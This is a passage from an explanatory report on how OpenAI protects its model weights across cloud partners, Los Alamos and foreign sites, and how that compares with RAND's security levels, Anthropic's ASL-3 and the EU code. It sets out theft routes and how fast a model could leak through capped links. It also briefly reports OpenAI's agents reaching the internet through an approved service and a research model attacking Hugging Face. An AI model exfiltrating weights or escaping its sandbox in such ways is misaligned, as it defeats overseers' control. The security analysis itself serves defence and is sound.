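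| A customer's closed system | The customer | The customer's administrators | The customer's | Los Alamos National Laboratory |

Microsoft and Amazon appear twice because each rents machines to OpenAI and also sells access to OpenAI's models itself.

### Rented machines

On 5 June 2024, OpenAI said its research environment was built on Azure. Six days later it announced with Microsoft and Oracle that it would also use Oracle's data centres, though it said pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its leading models would stay on supercomputers built with Microsoft. In January 2025 Oracle joined Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build very large data centres. That March CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, signed a five-year contract with OpenAI worth up to $11.9 billion. By July OpenAI had added Google's cloud to its public list of suppliers, and in November it agreed to buy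 $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years.

These announcements don't disclose which models run where. The best sign that weights are on several clouds is the job listing for an access manager, in which OpenAI says its identity team protects model weights "across multiple cloud environments".

A host's staff may be able to reach the weights without going through OpenAI's software. On a rented virtual machine, the host controls the hypervisor, a program that runs below the customer's operating system and can in principle read its memory. If OpenAI rents whole servers instead, the host's technicians can still remove a disk or attach a device. Cloud companies restrict such access tightly, and a thief can't read an encrypted disk without the key. But weights in use are decrypted in memory unless trusted computing protects them.

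OpenAI's insider-threat rules may not cover staff at outside hosts. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it screens "employees and contractors". A CoreWeave technician is neither in the usual sense, so CoreWeave is probably responsible for vetting its own technicians. OpenAI also says that access controls and inspections protect the infrastructure that hosts unreleased weights, but it doesn't say whether it inspects the sites itself or relies on the host to do so.

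Nevo and colleagues at RAND advise keeping copies of weights on a small number of controlled systems. Serving a popular model makes that hard, because each group of chips that runs the model has to hold all of it. If a company served one model from 72,000 chips in groups of 72, it would have 1,000 copies in memory, plus the stored files that each data centre loads them from. The number of hosts with different administrators probably affects the risk of theft more than the number of copies does, because machines under one well-run system share the same defences, while each additional host adds staff whom a thief could bribe.

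### Microsoft's licence

Since 2023 Microsoft has sold access to OpenAI's models through its Azure service, which it runs separately from OpenAI's own service. It needs working copies of the weights to do that, and its own engineers operate the machines.

OpenAI's current agreement with Microsoft dates from 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says its licence to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can serve its products from any cloud, though they normally launch first on Azure.

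A licence permits use, but it doesn't establish when Microsoft receives a model's weights or whether it receives the weights of every model. Microsoft (2025) published the most detailed public terms in an October 2025 summary of an earlier agreement. These terms refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

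| Subject | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Models and products, including those developed after AGI | Through 2032, with "appropriate safety guardrails" after AGI |
| Model weights and architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | Microsoft keeps its rights, and the shorter limit on research does not apply |
| Confidential research methods, and models meant only for internal use or research | Until an expert panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first |
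| OpenAI's consumer hardware | None |

OpenAI has called unreleased weights the most important thing to protect, yet under these terms Microsoft had rights even to models that OpenAI never meant to sell. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was probably one of these models. Microsoft may never have received a copy through those rights, and the summary does not cover how or when OpenAI hands models over.

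The April 2026 statement doesn't mention research or the panel. It announced an amendment, so the October terms on research may still stand, or the companies may have dropped them. It is also unclear where a model like GPT-6.1 Astra fits, because OpenAI built it for release and then held it back, so it is neither an internal-only model nor a product yet.

Microsoft may have had reasons to access the weights beyond running a service. The October terms let it pursue AGI alone and provided for its use of OpenAI's intellectual property in that work, subject to a limit on computing power far above what leading models needed at the time. People who build models need much freer access to weights than people who run them as a service, as OpenAI found with its own researchers.

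OpenAI has promised that nobody will gain access to its models without its "direct approval". Microsoft's licence is compatible with that promise because OpenAI agreed to the licence, but the approval covers the whole company for years, and Microsoft chooses which of its employees get access. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior US officials. The following year the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the breach, called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. The breach is a reason not to assume that a larger company's rules are stricter, though it involved email and so isn't evidence about how Microsoft guards OpenAI's weights.

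### Amazon's Bedrock service

Until April 2026, Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, as The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology* explains. The day after that ended, Amazon began offering them through Bedrock, a service from its cloud division, AWS, that gives customers access to models from many developers. Amazon (2026) gives the dates:

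- 28 April: a limited preview of OpenAI's latest models
- 1 June: general availability of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4
- 9 July: GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models
- 11 August: GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model trained for cybersecurity, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol adjusted for defensive work, both for approved customers only
- 8 September: GPT-6 Astra.

Amazon was running OpenAI's first Critical model five days after its release. In August OpenAI had said it required its "strictest level" of security for work involving Astra, but it has not explained how that requirement applies to a partner's machines.

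OpenAI tells developers in its Bedrock guide that AWS runs the infrastructure and controls accounts, logins and billing. The models run on an engine called Mantle, and AWS describes its security most fully in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. AWS says its staff cannot log in to the machines because it has left out the tools for remote login. Automated systems manage the machines instead. Software updates need a valid signature before they go live. The services that handle model weights also go through attestation, a check that a machine is running unmodified software.

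If this works as described, it is a stronger barrier than any OpenAI has described for its research clusters. AWS can be this strict because it is running a finished model, so nobody needs to open the file to change it. However, AWS's promise mainly covers customers' data. AWS doesn't say where Bedrock stores weights before loading them, who can read that storage, or how OpenAI delivers them. Anyone who can approve and sign new software can also still change what the machines do.

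AWS says that model developers have no access to the Bedrock account where the models run. OpenAI therefore can't log in to check on its weights there, and its detection tools presumably don't cover those machines. It has to rely on Amazon to notice and report a theft.

Distillation is also harder for OpenAI to detect when it happens through Amazon Bedrock. Under Bedrock's standard settings, AWS doesn't share customers' questions or the model's answers with OpenAI. For some of OpenAI's models, AWS keeps suspicious traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. If a company collected answers through Bedrock to train an imitation, the evidence would be in AWS's records. AWS may well pass on warnings, but OpenAI can't search those records as it can its own.

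### The copy at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs nuclear weapons for the US government. Scientists there would share the model with the two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

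Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 article by Joshua Keating, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, which OpenAI had released to the public the month before. The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. Scientists first used the model for general research, and by late August the supercomputer was on a classified network and available for weapons work.

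Carrying the weights by hand avoids the need to connect the two organisations' networks. It also creates a portable copy, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has said whether the files in the briefcases were encrypted.

Users at the three laboratories query the model from their desks, much as ChatGPT's customers do, without needing access to the weight files. The machine's administrators are the people most likely to have that access. They work for Triad National Security, the contractor that runs the laboratory for the government, under rules for classified work that include far deeper background investigations than a private employer's. By the usual measures of insider risk, the weights are probably safer with them than in OpenAI's research environment.

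But OpenAI gave up nearly all direct control. AccessManager doesn't work there, so OpenAI can't make access grants expire. It also can't see the logs or cut off a user, and because the system has no outside connection, OpenAI presumably has to make another delivery to update the model. In its announcement, it promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from OpenAI researchers who have clearances. That promise covers what scientists use the model for but doesn't address who can copy the weights.

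The laboratory will also eventually have to delete or destroy its copy. Supercomputers now last around three to five years, according to Vox, and Venado dates from 2024. Weapons laboratories have long experience of destroying classified disks, so this is less of a concern than it would be at an ordinary customer.

OpenAI wants more arrangements of this kind. In a May 2026 letter to congressional leaders, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that Venado "remains the exception" because the government had underinvested in such computers. He asked for secure, government-controlled computing capacity dedicated to national security. If Congress agrees, more copies of the weights will probably be stored in buildings where OpenAI's access rules don't apply.

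### Sites abroad

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025 to help foreign governments build AI infrastructure. That month it also announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. It announced Stargate Norway in July and Stargate UK in September, both with the British company Nscale. Such plans often change, and an announcement is not evidence that weights have reached a site.

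These sites would be hosting arrangements, but the buildings would be subject to another country's law. In its security paper for the programme, OpenAI promises oversight of "all personnel with access to our information systems, intellectual property, and models". It also acknowledges that some advanced models may present risks that are "incompatible with certain deployment environments", and promises to evaluate the risks before each deployment of a new model.

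OpenAI can mostly keep its promise about personnel through its own systems, by refusing a login to anyone it hasn't approved. It has less control over a technician who works for the host and can open a server cabinet without a login. The contracts, which are private, might let OpenAI veto individual technicians, bring its own guards or inspect the site unannounced, but without such terms the host decides who enters the room.

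A contract can't stop a government from enforcing its laws on its own territory. If police with a court order remove servers from a data centre abroad, they can't read the disks if these are encrypted and OpenAI holds the keys in the United States. If they instead keep the machines running, or order local engineers to cooperate in secret, the weights in memory are at risk unless trusted computing protects them. OpenAI's 2024 idea of a remote switch that wipes a site would also help, though using it in defiance of a court order could be a crime for the local staff.

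A review before deployment can't address later events. If relations with the host country worsen after the weights arrive, OpenAI can withhold its next model, but removing the current one requires the host's cooperation or a way to erase it remotely.

OpenAI gets some protection from where it puts different kinds of work. One of the paper's three principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, which suggests that sites abroad will mainly run released models for users. A thief at one of those sites would find fewer unfinished models and less research. But OpenAI doesn't promise to keep unreleased weights in the United States, and the weights of a released model are still worth stealing.

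US export rules may be a firmer safeguard than the promises in OpenAI's paper, which the company could change at any time. Sending advanced AI chips to the Emirates requires a US licence. Officials can attach security conditions to the licence, and breaching them has legal consequences. OpenAI says it is working with the agencies that oversee export controls.

### When OpenAI publishes the weights

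The two open-weight gpt-oss models of August 2025 have no access control. Amazon announced that it was offering both to its customers (AWS, 2025), and according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT OSS and NVIDIA Nemotron Models Available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), it later added them to its separate cloud for US government work. Because anyone can download the weights, Amazon's copies are no more sensitive than any others.

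OpenAI can't withdraw the open-weight models or make anyone install a safer version, and users can retrain them to answer requests they were trained to refuse. OpenAI therefore had to do all its safety work before release. It made the larger model as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity by retraining it, and concluded that the model still did not reach High capability. OpenAI needed this result because its Preparedness Framework requires security controls on High capability models, and it can't apply those controls to a file that anyone can download.

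OpenAI's October 2025 terms with Microsoft also limit open-weight releases to models that meet "requisite capability criteria", which the two companies did not publish. It isn't clear what terms applied when OpenAI released gpt-oss two months earlier.

The weights OpenAI has published reveal the models' structure, but OpenAI has not published the training data or most of the training method. Someone who stole the weights of a stronger model could likewise run and retrain it but not repeat the work that produced it.

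### How much of the June 2024 account still applies

OpenAI's June 2024 post covers an environment that OpenAI controlled on one company's cloud. The table shows what a reader can assume about copies of the weights elsewhere.

| Control in June 2024 | OpenAI's clusters on other clouds | Bedrock | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login through Microsoft's Entra ID | Possible, since Entra ID can handle logins to other companies' services | No, AWS controls access | No |
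| AccessManager, several approvers and expiring grants | Probably, since OpenAI built the service itself | No | No |
| Azure's permission checks on weight storage | No, OpenAI needs the other cloud's version | No | No |
| Private links to storage | Only with an equivalent from the host | Up to AWS | Closed network |
| Kubernetes rules and blocked outgoing traffic | Probably, if OpenAI rebuilt and tested them | Up to AWS | No internet connection |
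| Undisclosed detection controls | Only if the host's logs reach OpenAI | Probably not | No |
| Red teams and the penetration test | The 2024 test can't have covered later clusters | Up to AWS | Up to the laboratory |

OpenAI's own rules are easier to move to another cloud than Azure's features. OpenAI can require two people to approve access on any cloud, but it has to connect that requirement to each provider's permission system, and a mistake there could leave a way around the approval. For example, a storage account on a new cloud might accept a password created during setup but not recorded in AccessManager. OpenAI said in 2024 that it enforced its expected settings automatically, which should catch some of these mistakes if it extended the same system to the new hosts.

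The Frontier Governance Framework is a better basis for assuming that OpenAI's main rules apply whichever cloud hosts its weights. The framework lists protections for unreleased weights without naming any cloud, and Californian law requires OpenAI to follow it. So these protections should cover a copy of an unreleased model that OpenAI itself keeps at Oracle or CoreWeave. The framework's wording leaves unclear whether they also cover a copy that Microsoft holds under its licence.

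## How do OpenAI's disclosures compare with Anthropic's standard and RAND's security levels?

OpenAI's documents list controls but rarely state which attackers those controls should stop. Three other texts make that link clearer: the 2024 RAND study, the security standard that Anthropic activated in May 2025, and the EU code that OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy.

### RAND's attack routes and attackers

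For *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff from AI companies. They catalogued 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code, for example through a known bug that the company hasn't fixed
- stealing or guessing credentials
- defeating the access control system itself, for example through a flaw in its encryption
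- going around that system, for example by finding a second copy with weaker protection
- methods specific to AI, such as distillation
- getting data out of closed networks, or picking it up by eavesdropping
- physical entry, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in
- attacks through suppliers
- working through people, by bribery, extortion or placing a spy as a job candidate

Many of these routes are independent. An excellent login system does nothing about a bribed technician, and strict rules for the main storage account don't protect a copy left on another server. Nevo and colleagues therefore warn that extra spending on one group of routes doesn't make up for a gap in another.

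The experts then scored how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic protection, so an attacker who tries twenty times has better odds than the score indicates. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for one or both of the strongest, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss all eight. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Several with national security backgrounds said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

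Each security level is the protection needed against one class.

| Attacker | Level | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Access control and logs for the weights, login with more than one proof of identity, basic encryption |
| Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Weights only on servers, physical login keys, tracking of copies, an outside penetration test, staff on call at all hours |
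| Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | SL3 | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights, limits on how many people have access, an insider programme |
| Leading state hackers on standard operations, which they can mount over 100 times a year | SL4 | Physically separate storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, confidential computing |
| The most capable states on the few operations they care about most | SL5 | A completely isolated network, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

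The levels are cumulative, so a company with SL4 encryption and SL1 passwords is at SL1. A company also needs two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

SL2 doesn't address insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues call one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. They also wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now exists.

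RAND's security levels reflect informed opinions, and RAND did not intend them as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

It also covers only the weights. RAND's later study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapted it to training methods and found 44 routes by which they could leak, because a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen may reveal a secret method. RAND thought most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels of the adapted scale.

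### What SL3 and SL4 demand of staff

Under the arrangement OpenAI described in June 2024, a researcher with an approved grant can read a file of weights. At SL3 she could not, however many people approved, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. Nevo and colleagues offer three ways for her to work instead:

1. She sends inputs to the model through software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, and gets back only the outputs. For training experiments, she also gets signals that show how the model should change. Certification has to be strict, because even a function that returns one weight at a time can be run billions of times.
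2. She runs any code she likes on a machine that holds the weights, but only a small amount of data can leave it. The suggested total is less than 1% of the size of the weights per year.
3. She works without limits on computers that have no outside connection, in a place where nobody can carry storage devices in or out.

The suggested limits are 100 people for the second method, 50 for the third, and 20 for copying the weights. Nobody keeps permanent access. Staff can't make extra copies for convenience, and each authorised copy of a full model needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The weights are kept in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that aren't used for less secure work.

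Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. One drawback is that much of the popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights, so it would break such a limit.

SL3 also includes measures for employees. A company at this level checks every employee's background and extensively screens those with weight access every six months. It tells those with access that it monitors how they use the weights, and it trains all employees to report worrying behaviour. Nevo and colleagues cite a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed something wrong before the arrest. The outside testers should be an elite team with employee logins and access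 to the code, so they can attack as an insider would. OpenAI has said that outsiders test its defences, but it has not said whether they start with an employee's access.

One SL3 rule bars third-party services from accessing the weights, which is awkward for any company that sells its models through partners. Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's models on their own services, so a literal reading of the rule puts any model that either company holds below SL3, however well that company guards it.

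At SL4, security no longer depends on software at the critical points. The weights are kept on physically separate systems, and hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits how much data can leave, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year. Even two people acting together can't enter without further approval, and phones aren't allowed inside. Nobody can approve a change to the code that handles the weights until at least 24 hours after it is proposed, so a hacker who controls several accounts can't propose and approve one overnight. Hardware also prevents anyone from editing the logs.

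People with direct access to the weights are covered by a programme like the one the United States uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. It includes some monitoring and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies. This level also adds confidential computing, in which the protected area may run only audited, signed code that returns nothing but the model's answers.

At SL4, a security team of about 100 people or more can also refuse changes that developers, product managers and executives want, even when those changes matter commercially.

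### What Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standard when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this protection, but it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers.

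According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the standard should make the company highly protected against hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, "basic insiders", and state-sponsored groups that attack many targets rather than singling out Anthropic. It excludes states that target the company specifically and about ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic's stated reason is that testing should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to what these attackers can already do.

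The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have permanent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. The definition has little to do with skill, so it includes both the researcher in the earlier example and a colleague who has no access but may request it. The standard does cover an employee in sales who tries to steal the weights, which is useful but much easier to protect against.

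To get access to weights, an employee at Anthropic goes through what it calls two-party control:

1. She logs in with a physical security key.
2. She gives a reason for needing access.
3. A second person authorises the request at that time.
4. The permission ends automatically after a limited period.

OpenAI's AccessManager works similarly. Anthropic is more specific about the login key and the need to give a reason. Its rule applies to any employee who needs access to weights, while OpenAI's description covers storage accounts in its research environment. Neither company says how long approved access lasts or whether the approver must come from another team.

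Anthropic says its more than 100 new controls include two-party control and a restriction that lets only approved programs run on staff laptops, which blocks much ordinary malware. It also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles, while OpenAI has not published a comparable figure. RAND's SL3 suggests a security team of 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger, so Anthropic just meets that size if the adjacent roles count. Anthropic admitted that it still had to resolve exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but did not say how many there were.

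### How long a model takes to leave through a capped link

Anthropic's most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the places where weights are stored. A file of weights is much larger than most things a company needs to send out, so a low enough limit would slow a thief far more than it slows legitimate work. *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic's May 2025 announcement, describes these limits as preliminary and gives no figure. It does give the aim, which is to set limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish before someone noticed, even after breaking most other defences.

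The earlier example of a model with one terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits, illustrates how low a limit has to be. Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some leading models were already at least that large.

A thief doesn't need all of a one-terabyte weight file. Weights stored with 16 bits each still work fairly well when cut to 4 bits, which reduces the file to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of sub-networks, only some of which run at a time, and a quarter of the weights might be dangerous on their own, which would leave about 60 gigabytes. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file, or at most 100 gigabytes here.

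| Speed of the outgoing link | Full copy, 1 terabyte | Reduced copy, 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 9 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

The last row uses RAND's own example of a limit for researchers who run their own code on the weights. In the same passage, RAND suggests a looser alternative, a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of up to 50 accounts. A hacker who controlled all 50 could take 50 gigabytes a month and have the reduced copy in two months. Together, the accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60% of a one-terabyte model and far above the yearly total of 1% that RAND recommends. The quota would stay within that total only if the model were at least 60 terabytes. A limit on each account therefore needs to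 be combined with a limit on the total for all accounts.

Ordinary traffic makes this harder. Suppose a research cluster normally sends out 500 gigabytes of results and logs a day. A limit below that would stop work, and a thief who adds five gigabytes a day, 1% more, finishes the reduced copy in 20 days. The limit becomes useful only after the company has identified that traffic and moved or cut most of it. Anthropic says this forced it to understand how data leaves its systems and improved its ability to detect theft. Those gains may have mattered more at first than the limit itself.

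SL4 is even harder to meet for a company that sells its model's output. A yearly allowance of 5% on a one-terabyte model is 50 gigabytes, or roughly 260 words of English a second for all users of that copy combined. A rack of current AI chips can generate text many times faster. Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that the right threshold needed more research, and their experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work at all.

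OpenAI blocks traffic to unapproved destinations, whereas a speed limit would restrict how much data could leave for any destination, including approved ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through an approved service. A speed limit probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which didn't require moving a huge file, but it would have slowed anyone using the same gap to remove weights. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, its rate limit covers only interfaces to unreleased weights, not all the traffic leaving its clusters.

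### The dispute over Anthropic's insiders

Anthropic narrowed the standard's coverage of insiders on 14 May 2025, about a week before activating it. The earlier wording covered employees in general, but the new wording excluded anyone with access to systems that process weights.

Critics objected to the timing and the substance. They pointed out that Anthropic had not defined "systems that process model weights", so the exclusion could apply to a large share of its technical staff. It is also hard to see how Anthropic could be highly protected against a gang that takes over a researcher's login, as criminal hackers commonly do, if it isn't protected against theft by that researcher. Two-party control weakens this argument if the second person examines the request carefully.

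The critics also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement because it couldn't meet the old one. This would explain the timing, but so would more innocent explanations. For example, Anthropic might have met the old requirement with temporary measures that were too costly to keep.

Anthropic called the change minor. It argued that theft wasn't a large part of the danger from amateurs seeking weapons, and that the other danger the standard addressed, AI that speeds up AI research, didn't depend on theft either. The first argument has some force because amateurs are unlikely to steal a model themselves, but it is weaker if someone else steals the model for commercial reasons and it then spreads. The second is harder to accept, because a rival who stole a model that could do research would get the same speedup.

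The standard, part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), covers corporate espionage teams. A later essay, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that this must include any such team at Google, Microsoft or Amazon, whose machines run Anthropic's models. Anthropic's side replied that the May change had put this threat out of scope. The critic disagreed because the standard's list of threats still includes corporate espionage. If Anthropic's reading is right, the term "sophisticated insider" covers people who have never worked for Anthropic, such as a cloud company's engineers.

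Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the ASL-3 measures still apply to all its models and that security must now protect against insider threats, which appears to reverse much of the 2025 exclusion. Anthropic also recommended that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and named RAND's SL4. The recommendation doesn't mean Anthropic has done this itself, but it sets a demanding test because a chief executive can usually order an exception. OpenAI has not said whether its approval rules bind its own executives.

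### The EU code and OpenAI's headings

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires a company to set a "security goal" that names the attackers it aims to stop. These must include at least outsiders who don't work for a state, and insiders. The company chooses how far to go beyond that minimum, taking into account what its models can do. An appendix lists security measures under five headings, and a company may replace a measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective.

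OpenAI's four headings match the last four of the Code's five almost word for word: "protection of unreleased model parameters", "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", "insider threats" and "security assurance". OpenAI changed "parameters" to "weights" in the first and kept the rest. It has no separate section for the Code's remaining heading, general security, though its paragraphs on ISO standards and layered controls cover part of it.

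The Code places sandboxes under insider threats because it treats a model that copies out its own weights as a kind of insider, which is probably why OpenAI puts them there too. The Code's protections apply until a company publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. The match between the two texts suggests that OpenAI's term "unreleased" includes the models behind ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI has never published.

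Under the headings, OpenAI is less exact than the Code:

- The Code calls for an internal register of every device and location that stores weights. OpenAI doesn't mention one.
- The Code specifies encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys kept in a dedicated security chip. OpenAI lists encryption in storage and transit but no strength, and no place for the keys.
- The Code includes confidential computing where appropriate, which OpenAI leaves out.
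- The Code sets a maximum of six months between audits of who can reach the weights through interfaces. OpenAI promises "regular review".
- The Code includes limiting how many people can reach weights through an interface without extra hardening. OpenAI restricts such interfaces to "authorized personnel".
- The Code includes checks of training data for tampering, which OpenAI's section on insiders doesn't mention.

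OpenAI may still comply despite these gaps. It describes its document as a public summary of a fuller framework, which EU officials can obtain. The fuller version may contain the register, the audit dates and a security goal. The missing goal matters most to the public, because without it readers can't judge whether the controls are sufficient.

### The four texts side by side

In the table, "not disclosed" means the company hasn't said whether it has the control, which may well exist. "Absent" means a document that sets requirements doesn't include the item, or a company has expressly excluded it. OpenAI's column draws on all its statements since 2024, and Anthropic's draws mainly on its 2025 report.

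| | OpenAI | Anthropic, ASL-3 | EU Code | RAND SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff access | Several approvers for stored weights, expiring grants. Number of people: not disclosed | A second person approves each request, expiring grants. Number of people: not disclosed | Only people and software that need it. Maximum number: absent | No direct reading. At most 100 people with capped output, 50 on an isolated network |
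| Number of weight copies | Not disclosed | Restricted storage locations. Number: not disclosed | Register of all copies. Maximum number: absent | A few central locations, and 20 people who can make copies |
| Outgoing traffic | Approved destinations only, some clusters offline, rate limits on interfaces. Figure: not disclosed | Preliminary speed limits. Figure: not disclosed | Rate limits as one way to harden interfaces. Figure: absent | Suggested cap of 1% of the weights a year for people who run their own code |
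| Insider programme | Screening, training, monitoring and investigators. Frequency of screening: not disclosed | In 2025, covered only staff without access to systems that process weights. Protection against the others: absent until 2026 | Background checks for people who could reach weights, and training | Checks on all staff, with screening every six months for those with weight access |
| Hardware protection for weights in use | An aim in 2024. Current use for research: not disclosed | Not disclosed | Confidential computing where appropriate | Absent, since it begins at SL4 |
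| Outside testing | Red teams, penetration tests, SOC 2 and ISO audits. Findings: not disclosed | Penetration tests, bug bounty, audits of the ASL-3 design. Findings: largely not disclosed | External reviews, red teams, bug bounty | Elite team with code and employee logins |
| Named attacker | Types of attacker named, but not which ones the controls should stop: not disclosed | Criminals, corporate spies and others, with targeted state attacks excluded | The company must name its own | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |

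No cell in OpenAI's column reads "absent", because OpenAI hasn't publicly ruled out any of these measures. That is a weakness of its disclosures rather than a point in their favour. Anthropic's exclusion of some insiders drew criticism within days, but nobody can make the same objection to OpenAI because it hasn't said which attackers it excludes.

### Which RAND level OpenAI's text could support

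OpenAI's public text best fits SL2 and parts of SL3. It covers most of what SL2 adds, including encrypted storage, central key management, logging, outside penetration tests, bug bounties and round-the-clock on-call staff. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether it keeps weights on servers and off laptops, or whether it tracks or prevents extra copies, both of which SL2 requires. Laboratories may not always follow the laptop rule. In an undated talk on data-centre security hosted by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, a speaker said that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, but did not name any laboratory.

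Several of OpenAI's controls belong to RAND's SL3, such as approval by more than one person for sensitive code, rate limits on interfaces and an insider programme. But its disclosures don't show that it meets SL3 as a whole, because researchers granted access can apparently read weight files directly, OpenAI has published no limit on the number of people with access, and partners hold copies of some of its models. Its controls may have changed since. The offline clusters it described in late 2026 resemble SL3's isolated network and go beyond what many companies do. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people can use them, or whether anything stops someone from carrying data out.

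OpenAI doesn't claim a RAND level in either of its frameworks or in its 2024 posts. The closest it has come was in May 2024, when it said it would ultimately need to resist "sophisticated state actor attacks". On RAND's scale, that requires at least SL4, or SL5 if a leading state made OpenAI a top priority. Outsiders can't tell where OpenAI's own "strictest level", which it required for Astra, would fall on that scale.

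Anthropic's document is clearer than OpenAI's, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic's weights are safer. In May 2025, Anthropic replaced a loose phrase about employees with exact definitions of two kinds of insider. An outsider judging only the wording would have rated the new version higher, even though Anthropic promised less in it.

A company could also enforce every SL3 measure while publishing no more than OpenAI has. Public criticism is a poor guide to actual security because critics tend to target precise claims. The essay on cloud providers could accuse Anthropic of breaking its commitment only because Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would defend against. OpenAI relies on several of the same providers but has made no comparable promise.

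Clear wording still has some value as evidence, because an employee who knows that a rule is being ignored can point to the exact sentence, and a company that expects this has a reason not to write rules it can't follow. But the effect is modest, and it disappears if the company can rewrite a rule a week before the rule takes effect.

A fair comparison would need the same test at both companies. A red team could start with one ordinary researcher's account at each company and try to move 100 gigabytes of weights to a machine outside it. The results, and the time each company took to notice, would be better evidence of their security than any comparison of their documents.

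## Who can check what OpenAI says?

An outside team could run such a test only if OpenAI allowed it or was forced to. A few bodies have some power to force the company, and in November 2026 it began admitting outside assessors voluntarily. The table shows the situation as of early December 2026.

| Checker | What it can see | Can it insist on more? | What it has published about weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
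| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Documents and briefings from management | Yes | Nothing known |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors | Controls, but only in the systems OpenAI submits | No | Nothing known |
| California's attorney general | Documents | Yes, by subpoena and through the courts | Nothing known on theft of weights |
| The European Commission | Documents, and models it chooses to test | Yes | Nothing known |
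| Assessors working inside OpenAI | Some controls, mainly the monitoring of models | No | Reports still to come |
| Journalists and the public | Neither, except through leaks | No | Accounts from unnamed staff |

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, a week before the company's post on its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI (2024), four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Five senior staff also sat on it, including Matt Knight, then head of security. Six of the nine original members therefore worked for the company whose practices they were reviewing. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

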